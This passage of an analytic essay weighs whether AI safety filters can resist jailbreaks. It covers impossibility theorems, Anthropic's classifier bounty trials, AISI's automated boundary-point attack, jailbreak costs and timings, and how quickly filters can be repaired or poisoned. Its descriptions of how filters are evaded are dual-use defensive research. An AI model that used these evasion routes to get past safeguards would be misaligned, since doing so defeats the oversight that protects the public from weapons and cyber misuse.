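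Ball and colleagues constructed the model in the theorem for the proof. *Lecture 18* (2026), Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, states that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the theorem supports. In the first version of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues acknowledged that the model's behaviour might be contrived. They argue that it still matters because an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside the model.

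If the model takes *t* steps to produce each token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and *t* were a trillion, the limit would be about a million steps. As *t* grows, *t*^ε shrinks toward zero as a fraction of *t*, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that always gets a tenth as many steps as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own, which is more than this theorem shows.

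The number of consecutive steps a filter can take matters more than its size, because parallel computation does not make a time-lock puzzle faster to solve. Models that reason at length before answering take many such steps. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that, in practice, filters must decide quickly from a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can carry out long chains of reasoning.

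A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It assumes that recognising the harm in an answer may take far more computation than the filter can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem has little bearing on outputs whose harm is easy to recognise, which they note would be simple to filter.

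The researchers also ran small experiments with 1,097 published jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, let through 79%. When the prompts were encoded with one of five simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the code, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. The results confirm that these filters often miss harmful prompts in disguised text, but they do not test the theorem, because a filter could decode the prompts with very little computation.

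### Replies to the impossibility arguments

One reply is that a harmful input can exist without an attacker being able to find or use it. Nobody has shown that a commercial model behaves like the one Ball and colleagues constructed. The disguises in Glukhov and colleagues' argument work only if the model can apply them accurately, and models in 2023 often made mistakes when instructed to do so.

An operator who relies on this reply gives up any guarantee and has to keep measuring how hard the filter is to beat. The protection may also weaken as models improve, since a model that follows complicated instructions more reliably can also follow disguised ones. Ball and colleagues add that weaknesses that seem contrived are sometimes practical to exploit. In 2016, a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency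 network. That example shows only that such things can happen, and the adaptive tests are more direct evidence that attackers can find inputs that work.

Another reply is that a filter doesn't have to understand a text to block it. It could refuse anything that looks encoded, which would probably have stopped many of the altered prompts in Ball and colleagues' experiment. But this rule would also block people who work with unusual file formats, and perhaps those who write in languages the filter handles badly. Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter filter that allows only texts built from approved templates. Developers could check every template in advance, but if they restricted both requests and answers this way, the model would be little more than a lookup table.

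Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a more selective method, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020 for classifiers in general. The system searches for two rules that both fit all its training data but classify the new input differently, and abstains if it finds such a pair. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the system rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and that on hostile ones it nearly always either answers correctly or abstains. The proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known family of limited complexity, which is doubtful for harmful language. The system also has to fit two rules for every input, which would take a lot of computation at the scale of a chatbot.

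The harmful prompts in Ball and colleagues' theorem look like ordinary ones, so blocking unreadable text would not stop them. A filter could stop them only by blocking ordinary prompts too. Amer and colleagues warn that this kind of caution can itself be dangerous, because the blocked material may include a warning or remedy that someone needs.

A third reply is to let the filter use the model's own computation. The main theorem assumes that the filter works from outside the model, and Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that filtering requires access to a model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly criticizes separate filters because each check needs a full pass through a second model, which has no access to the first model's internals. A probe avoids both problems. If a model has to work out a hidden instruction before following it, its activations may reveal the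 instruction even though the text does not. The probe would have to keep monitoring while the model works, because there might be nothing to detect when the prompt arrives.

A probe works only with the model it was built for, and Shire and Kim's results show how an update to that model can disrupt the probe. A regulator or customer without access to the model's weights cannot build one, which is partly why Ball and colleagues want auditors to have that access. No one has proved that a probe would catch every hidden instruction, and Glukhov and colleagues expected such guarantees to be hard to establish.

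An operator could instead give a separate filter as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that people could use such a filter in place of the model if they trusted it, and would need a way to make the filter itself safe if they didn't. The theorem does not rule out a filter this powerful, but attackers might still find inputs that fool it.

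## How much it costs to break a strong filter

The impossibility arguments don't rule out a filter that is very expensive to break, and this possibility is the strongest argument for fixed filters. An operator only needs a filter that costs more to break than the attack is worth. With such a filter, the fourth premise would fail even if the other four held.

Suppose that finding a jailbreak costs *F*, that each use costs a further *c* (perhaps for a new account), and that each use is worth *v* to the attacker. After *n* uses, the attacker has come out ahead if

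*n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*

If *F* is $20,000, *c* is $100 and *v* is $600, the attacker needs more than 40 uses to profit. A fraudster with hundreds of targets might go ahead, while someone with a single target would not. But a person planning a mass killing may value a single use so highly that $20,000 would deter them only if they couldn't raise the money.

*F* is a less reliable barrier than it looks, for two reasons. Attackers can share it, because once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, others can use it without having to find one themselves. And *v* includes only what the attacker gains over their next-best option, so it falls when another model offers the same help with weaker protection.

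### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented strong filter. They are mainly meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built the first version, were mainly concerned about people without scientific training, who can't check whether an answer is correct and need detailed help with many steps. A jailbreak that occasionally extracts a single fact helps them little, so the developers concentrated on universal jailbreaks and accepted that the filter would sometimes let harmful information through.

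The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which kinds of content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the blocked categories include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what is allowed makes the classifiers less likely to refuse harmless questions.

Anthropic turns these rules into training data using a language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The model writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic also translates and paraphrases the examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. It adds harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like, then fine-tunes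 language models on all of this data.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Its training minimises

*L* = λ*N* + Σ *E*(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the answer. The label *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens, and *E* is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. *N* measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token, and λ sets how much that counts. Because every partial answer carries the label of the whole, the classifier learns to recognise answers that are heading towards something harmful.

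This method helps with part of the snapshot problem. If a new kind of harm appears, the operator can add a category to the constitution and generate examples of it without waiting for real ones. The method helps less with new forms of attack, because the synthetic jailbreaks use techniques already known when Anthropic generated the data, or variations that a model could derive from them.

### The 2025 trials

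Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got all ten answered, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The next version was cheaper to run and refused much less. Anthropic ran a static test of it using 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. With only the model's trained refusals in place, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%.

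In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack this version for a week. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

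The 3,700 hours cover the work of all the participants, but a two-person team found the universal jailbreak. In a seven-day trial, two people can have spent at most 336 hours between them. An attacker who had to hire a crowd without knowing who in it would succeed would need closer to 3,700 hours of work. An attacker who already has the right skills, or knows someone who does, would need far fewer.

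The trial also favoured attackers in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who kept triggering them. The trial is therefore a good test of a fixed filter, but it understates how well a filter would hold up if its operator were actively defending it.

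### What the January 2026 version repaired

Testers got past the first version in two ways. They got the model to give answers that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request, and they hid requests from the input classifier by scattering them through harmless material. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier to deal with both, then put much of their effort into making it cheaper to run.

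In the final two-stage system, a probe determines which exchanges a separate text classifier also checks. The combined score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This combination works better than two text classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four successive systems, offering up to $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column compares the computing power each filter uses with that of the first design.

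| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* refused 0.05% of real traffic, and the paper estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In roughly 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

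The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker because testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system had been as weak as the first design, testers making 198,000 attempts would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak. They had found four universal jailbreaks in the first design, and at that rate they would have had about a 32% chance of finding none in the final system.

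The hours that successful testers reported are a better guide to how long a skilled attacker would need. The four universal jailbreaks against the first design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk jailbreak against the final system took 30 hours and was not universal. These figures leave out the people who tried and failed, and the bounty results also miss some successful attacks. Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak for the third system that answered every question in full detail, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

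### An automated attack for a few hundred dollars

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026, describes an automated attack that could see only whether the filter had blocked each input. The paper reports that the attack beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with 800,000 queries, at a cost of about $210.

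Those sums exclude labor, which makes up most of the cost. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and fewer queries, most of whom couldn't carry out an attack like this. But attackers can share expertise. If someone released working software, later users would pay only to run it, which is why AISI has published neither the code nor some of the details.

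AISI also worked from accounts that were exempt from bans. As an invented example, suppose a filter blocks half of 660,000 queries and the operator closes an account after 100 blocks. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which at $20 each would cost $66,000, or 200 times as much as the queries. The price of such an attack may therefore depend more on how an operator handles accounts than on how accurate its filter is. AISI accordingly recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts.

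Improving the classifier itself may not help much. Anthropic's researchers later ran the same attack on three Claude models and reported the results in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, got past the exchange classifier Anthropic was using at the time. The researchers scored each exchange separately, so they did not test measures that compare requests. According to AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed defences against this particular attack.

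### Jailbreaks can spoil the answer

A model can also give worse answers when it has to work through an elaborately disguised request, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. A drop that large could ruin the plan of an attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

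More capable models lose much less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* compares 28 jailbreaks on five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, with the maximum reasoning allowed, lost 7.7%, and only about 2% under the automated attack. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised requests that weaker models can't.

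The loss remains larger on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where the model acted as an agent, jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. The loss may therefore last longer for attackers who want a model to do complicated work than for those who want facts. Anthropic's researchers advise developers not to rely on it in either case.

### Times and prices for other models

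AISI has tested many companies' safeguards, and the time its experts need to break them is a rough measure of how strong they are. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives three comparisons of the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

| What AISI compared | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | about 10 minutes (other harmful topics) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
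| The latest models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows the 40-fold rise that AISI announced in December 2025. That figure slightly overstates the change, because the testers broke the older model with a public attack they already knew and so spent no time looking for one. The times also exclude the two years the team had spent building its skills and tools, so a newcomer would need longer.

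The second row shows that progress has been narrow. Companies put most of their work into a few dangerous subjects, so a model can be hard to jailbreak for help with a biological weapon and easy to jailbreak for nearly everything else. Davies attributes the improvement to this work rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

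*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article that ran under this title in Malaysia's The Star, reports that in spring 2026 the same team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and get hacking advice. This doesn't mean that filters had become weaker since the seven-hour result, because the two tests may have involved different companies' models and different topics. But breaking the best safeguards evidently still took AISI's experts hours rather than weeks.

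*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates costs in dollars. The team, from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tested four models in July 2026. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, covering several kinds of weapon and cyberattacks. For the two strongest models, the table includes a lower limit taken from FAR.AI's summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

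| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 designed | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what anyone would pay. The limit of $14,000 also applies only to this kind of search. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target. AISI's attack did adapt, and it beat comparable filters for a few hundred dollars in queries, so the price of breaking a filter depends on the method of attack.

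The difference in price between models matters as much as the highest price. An attacker who needs help that any of the four models can give has no reason to spend $14,000 breaking one model's filter when $58 is enough to break another's. A strong filter on one model makes an attack expensive only if the attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere.

### How long a filter has to hold

The cheapest alternative is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can run it without a filter and can also remove its trained refusals. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes an early case in which researchers spent $200 to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 without reducing its general ability. Some models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes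 an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks.

Once an open-weight model can give the same help as a filtered one, an attacker gains nothing by bypassing the filter. The useful life of a filter therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no better open-weight model had replaced it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six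 months behind at release.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published Barry's analysis *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model released in November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks built for testing attacks.

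For a given level of capability, a filter on a leading model can make a big difference for roughly three to seven months. This is only an estimate, because similar benchmark scores don't guarantee similar help with a particular crime, and the lag of open-weight models could change quickly if companies stopped releasing their best ones or began releasing them sooner.

The cost argument is easier to satisfy when a jailbreak is useful for a limited time, because a filter that delays attackers also reduces what they can gain. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $1,000 a day until an open-weight model offers the same help on day 93, and the operator never repairs the filter. An attacker who finds the jailbreak on day 10 gains $83,000, while one who finds it on day 80 gains $13,000. If the search costs $30,000, the attacker profits only by finding the jailbreak before day 63. The filter therefore has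 to hold for a large part of the 93 days, but AISI's experts have needed only hours to find a jailbreak.

AI Frontiers is more pessimistic, arguing that the spread of open-weight models may make the security of closed models moot. The main counter-argument is that the months before open-weight models catch up may matter most, because nobody has yet prepared for the misuse of a new ability. AISI describes this lag as advance notice of when the ability will become available without a closed developer's protections. Security engineers could use those months to find and fix flaws with a model that attackers can't yet use freely. Each new leading model starts another such period, so successive filters could keep the most capable model of the moment away from most attackers, even if each filter matters only briefly.

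The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can act. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but preparing for a new biological threat could take far longer than seven months. Even in software, a fix may not reach users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

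## How fast a filter can be repaired

An operator can also make a jailbreak less valuable by repairing the filter soon after attackers start using the jailbreak. The first premise, that the decision rule stays the same between updates, is true of any filter, but a fixed rule helps attackers little if the next update comes a day later. The fourth premise, that attackers are faster than the operator, therefore depends on exposure time, which includes the time taken to notice the attack as well as to repair the filter.

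### A simple model of exposure time

Suppose new attacks appear at random, at an average rate of *r* a day, and each stays open for *T* days. An attack is open today if it appeared within the past *T* days, so *rT* attacks are open on average. To find the chance that none is open, divide those *T* days into *n* short intervals. Each has a chance of about *rT*/*n* of containing a new attack, so the chance that none does is about (1 − *rT*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches *e*^(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter. Both results still hold if some attacks stay open longer than others, provided these times are independent of each other and *T* is their average.

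Ming and colleagues report that 15 new threats got past Sangfor's filter in two months of 2026, or about 0.25 a day. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting its classifiers to fix a weakness often takes 1 to 10 days. The table combines these figures with two assumptions about how long the operator takes to notice each attack.

| Time to notice | Time to repair | Attacks open on average | Share of time with none open |
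|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 0.25 | 78% |
| None | 10 days | 2.5 | 8% |
| 20 days | 1 day | 5.25 | 0.5% |
| 20 days | 10 days | 7.5 | 0.06% |

An operator who relies on public sources could plausibly take 20 days to notice an attack, close to the 23 days that new jailbreak families took to reach prompt-sharing websites in Shen and colleagues' data. With a delay that long, faster repair hardly helps, because the filter would be free of open attacks only 0.7% of the time even if repairs were instant. For the filter to be free of them half the time, the operator would have to notice each attack and repair the filter within 2.8 days.

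The rate at which new attacks succeed matters as much as the exposure time. If only one new attack a year succeeded against a filter, an exposure time of 21 days would leave the filter with no open attacks 94% of the time. An operator can therefore repair a strong filter slowly but has to repair a weak one very quickly.

The model is too simple in several ways. Attacks often come in groups, because people copy and vary a method that works. If Sangfor's threats had arrived three at a time and each had taken 10 days to fix, the average number open would still be 2.5, but there would be no open threats 43% of the time instead of 8%. The rate also counts only the threats that Sangfor noticed, and the true number may be higher. The model also treats a method that one person keeps secret the same as one that thousands use.

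A few slow repairs can also greatly raise the average repair time. Anthropic expects sophisticated attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness to take weeks to months to fix, and in its later work on Claude Fable 5's safeguards it allows for the possibility of jailbreaks with no near-term mitigation. Suppose an operator fixes 14 of 15 attacks in a day each and the last one in 60 days. The average is then 4.9 days, and the share of time with no unfixed attacks falls from 78% to 29%.

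Finally, the model assumes that the operator can work on any number of repairs at once. Sangfor's engineers used to handle at most three or four new threats a month. At that pace they would have fixed six to eight of the 15 in two months, and the backlog would have kept growing, so exposure time would have had no stable average.

### What one example of a jailbreak is worth

Most recent systems for repairing filters quickly build on an idea from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers get better at noticing and blocking new jailbreaks instead of trying to build a filter that resists every one. In this method, the developer gives a language model a few examples of a new jailbreak, and the model writes about a thousand variations on them, each with a different harmful request. The developer then trains the filter on these variations together with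 harmless messages.

The researchers tested this with six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, using Llama Guard 2 to screen the requests. They measured the success rate as the share of jailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer. After the filter had trained on variations of a single example of each strategy, the success rate of new prompts that used the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also prepared an altered version of each strategy that the filter had not seen, to imitate attackers who modify a method after it stops working. The success rate of these altered versions fell by a factor of more than 15.

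The generated variations account for much of this. Averaged over the familiar and altered strategies, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on a thousand variations of each. Peng and colleagues also tried the repair that needed the fewest resources, text-matching rules written by a language model. These rules blocked the familiar strategies almost as efficiently as retraining but did much worse on the altered ones.

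The test favours the defender in two ways. The researchers prepared the altered strategies in advance, so no attacker saw the repaired filter and responded to it. The altered strategies also closely resembled the originals. A filter trained this way might not stop an unrelated method, just as Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed most automated attacks of kinds that were not in its training data.

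Peng and colleagues also assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak by examining the answer afterwards, so they measured how well a repair works once the operator has noticed the attack.

### Sangfor's repairs

Sangfor's system shows how quickly a company can repair a filter in production. The repair begins when security staff confirm a new threat, either a new disguise or a new kind of harm. They write a description and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in five hours. An automated check takes another three hours to remove faulty examples and concentrate the rest on cases the current filter gets wrong. Training the new version takes six hours on eight processors.

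A repair takes about 16 hours in total, or 24 if the new version needs an extra round of correction. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats without engineers taking over. It failed twice on the fifteenth, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

The filter improved greatly on each threat. The original filter caught 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless messages on the subject. After the repair, it caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. The filter also did well on published attacks that Sangfor reproduced for the test, including some it had not trained on.

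These repairs take about as long as a skilled attacker needs to develop a jailbreak. The universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's first classifier design took an average of 27 hours each. That filter was different and probably stronger, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on the claim that attackers always find new methods faster than an operator can fix the old ones. At 16 to 24 hours each, the 15 repairs would have taken no more than a quarter of the two months, so there would have been time for many more.

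However, Sangfor counts the 16 to 24 hours from when its staff confirm the threat, so the figure excludes the time taken to notice the attack. It also excludes the review before release. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass that review, rather than on engineering.

### Noticing the attack

Sangfor learns of new disguises from customers, its own testers, published research and security forums. To find new kinds of harm, it measures how far each conversation is from anything in the filter's training data and groups the unusual ones. Staff review a group once it has 30 conversations. If attackers used a new method three times a day, the group would take ten days to reach that size, and someone who stopped after 20 attempts would never trigger a review.

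An automatic detector may also rely on the wrong signs. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, the self-updating filter from Yang and colleagues, on six of Sangfor's threats. Its detector of unusual prompts completely missed two kinds of misinformation because they were written in ordinary language. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats.

Anthropic has three main ways to notice attacks. Classifiers examine traffic after the fact, and can be slower and more thorough because they don't have to keep up with a conversation. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials. Anthropic also pays people who report a universal jailbreak, and offered up to $26,000 at the time of its report. These rewards can reduce the time to notice an attack to zero, because a tester may report the method before anyone misuses it.

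Updating on a fixed schedule adds more delay. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for newly published jailbreaks at an interval its operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. On average, a new method appears halfway through the interval, so a weekly search adds about three and a half days and a monthly one about 15. At Sangfor's rate of new threats, relying only on a monthly search would leave nearly four attacks open on average. The filter reduces this problem by also learning from its own cases between searches.

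Weekly updates were enough in Piet and colleagues' study of jailbreaks from 2023, but those attackers were not targeting the filter. An attacker who tests each new version as soon as it appears may need much less than a week to get past it.

### Updated filters under adaptive attack

A repair that stops a known attack could still leave the filter easy to break with a slightly different one. The only way to find out is to let an attacker respond to the repaired version, which many evaluations don't do. Sangfor's main results, like those in *Rapid Response*, come from fixed test sets.

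Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) ran adaptive tests in *Self-Evolving Defense*. Their defence is a growing collection of written rules for an AI agent, rather than a separate filter. After each task, a language model reads the full record and judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, it turns the failure into a general rule about what to check and how to respond. Before the next task, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. A repair therefore needs no retraining and can take effect on the next task.

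The researchers used two automated attacks that revised their prompts after seeing the agent's responses. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack eventually succeeded, with no defence, with the fixed filter Llama Guard 3, and with the learned rules.

| Model running the agent | Attack | No defence | Fixed filter | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | First | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
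| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Second | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | First | 30.3% | 29.3% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Second | 15.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | First | 19.4% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Second | 28.1% | 15.6% | 10.5% |

The fixed filter made almost no difference in several of these tests, while the learned rules reduced the attacks' success in all of them. Some of that advantage may come from the type of defence rather than from its updates. To separate these effects, Le and colleagues stopped the system from learning after the first 100 harmful requests and let the second attack continue. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with rules that kept growing.

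Most of the benefit therefore came from rules the system already had when learning stopped. This is evidence against the strongest form of the snapshot argument, because a fixed defence built from recent attacks remained useful against an attacker who kept adapting. Continued updating still prevented almost a third of the remaining successful attacks. The first few attacks in a run tended to succeed because the system started with no rules. Le and colleagues also expect the system to perform worse against attacks very different from those it has seen.

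*DARWIN* more directly tests a filter and an attacker that develop together. Its attacking program collects and invents methods of disguising requests, and the filter trains on the results over 20 rounds. The researchers saved seven versions of each and ran every attacker against every filter, allowing up to 60 queries per harmful request. An attack succeeded if the filter passed a prompt that still asked for the same harmful thing.

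Later filters resisted earlier attackers better, so the training had a lasting effect. But later attackers easily beat earlier filters. An attacker with 150 methods succeeded on 84% of requests against the filter saved when the attacker had only 50. An operator who stopped updating the filter at that point would have faced the problem that the snapshot argument describes.

Updating also helped against unfamiliar attacks. *DARWIN* kept some kinds of attack out of training, and their success rate fell from 54% against the earliest saved filter to 26% against the latest. When the attacker's collection stayed at 50 methods throughout training, the rate ended at 49%. The held-out prompts did not change in response to the filter, so an attacker who adapted them would probably have done better than 26%.

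After attackers adapt, a single system can still protect well against some kinds of attack and poorly against others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that load add-on packages of instructions. Its developers improved the guard over several rounds, then attacked it again with a program that could revise its attempts three times. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on privacy and data flow from 43.3% to 8.3%, but it reduced the rate for another group of attacks only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An average over all the groups would have hidden how little the guard helped against that second group.

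### What email spam suggests

Email spam is the most encouraging precedent for fighting adaptive attackers with constant updates. For decades, spammers have reworded their messages to get past filters, and no fixed filter has ever stopped them. Yet users of large email providers now see only a small fraction of the spam sent to them.

Providers achieved this partly by retraining their filters continually. They also pool reports. When one person marks a message as spam, the provider can use that report to protect everyone else, and providers share lists of servers known to send spam. They also give senders a reputation based on past behaviour. They treat a new server with more suspicion whatever its messages contain, so a spammer who finds wording that passes the filter still needs a sender that the provider trusts.

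Spam is also an easier problem, mainly because one missed message does little harm. A spammer makes money only by reaching very many people. If a campaign has 10 million messages and the provider repairs its filter after the first 100,000, the filter can still stop the other 99%. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that rapid repair of AI safeguards works best when each failure matters little, and may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

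Anthropic argues that even weapons misuse leaves time for repairs, because it expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If such a project took 60 days and each jailbreak worked for 11 days, the attacker would need six in a row. But this argument depends on the attacker needing advice throughout. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help, in which case a repair on day 11 would come too late. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it considered them less likely.

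Reports of jailbreaks are also harder to get than reports of spam. Spam's recipients are its victims, so they have a reason to report it, while someone who jailbreaks a model has got what they wanted and will keep quiet. An AI operator has to rely on monitoring, paid testers and investigators instead of millions of free reports. Prompt injection is closer to spam because the user is the victim, but users can report an injection only if they notice that their agent has done something wrong.

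Reputation may transfer better from email filters to AI filters. An account with a long record of ordinary use is harder to replace than a prompt, just as a trusted server is harder to replace than the wording of an email. But AI companies want to serve new customers from their first message, and an attacker can steal or buy an established account.

### The hazards of frequent updates

A filter that learns from attacks gives attackers some control over what it learns. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the method from *Rapid Response* and found that tampering with 1% of the training data could make the new filter block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless input, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests. They conclude that fast adaptation is in tension with resistance to manipulation. This is one reason Sangfor still has people confirm each threat, which delays the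 repair but makes it harder for an attacker to feed the system false examples.

New training can also make a filter worse at recognising old attacks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful inputs a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. After repeated updates, AdaptiveGuard typically scored 85% on the kinds of prompt it had originally trained on, while a version of LlamaGuard updated in the same way scored 80%. AdaptiveGuard's score varied by only about 0.4% during the updates.

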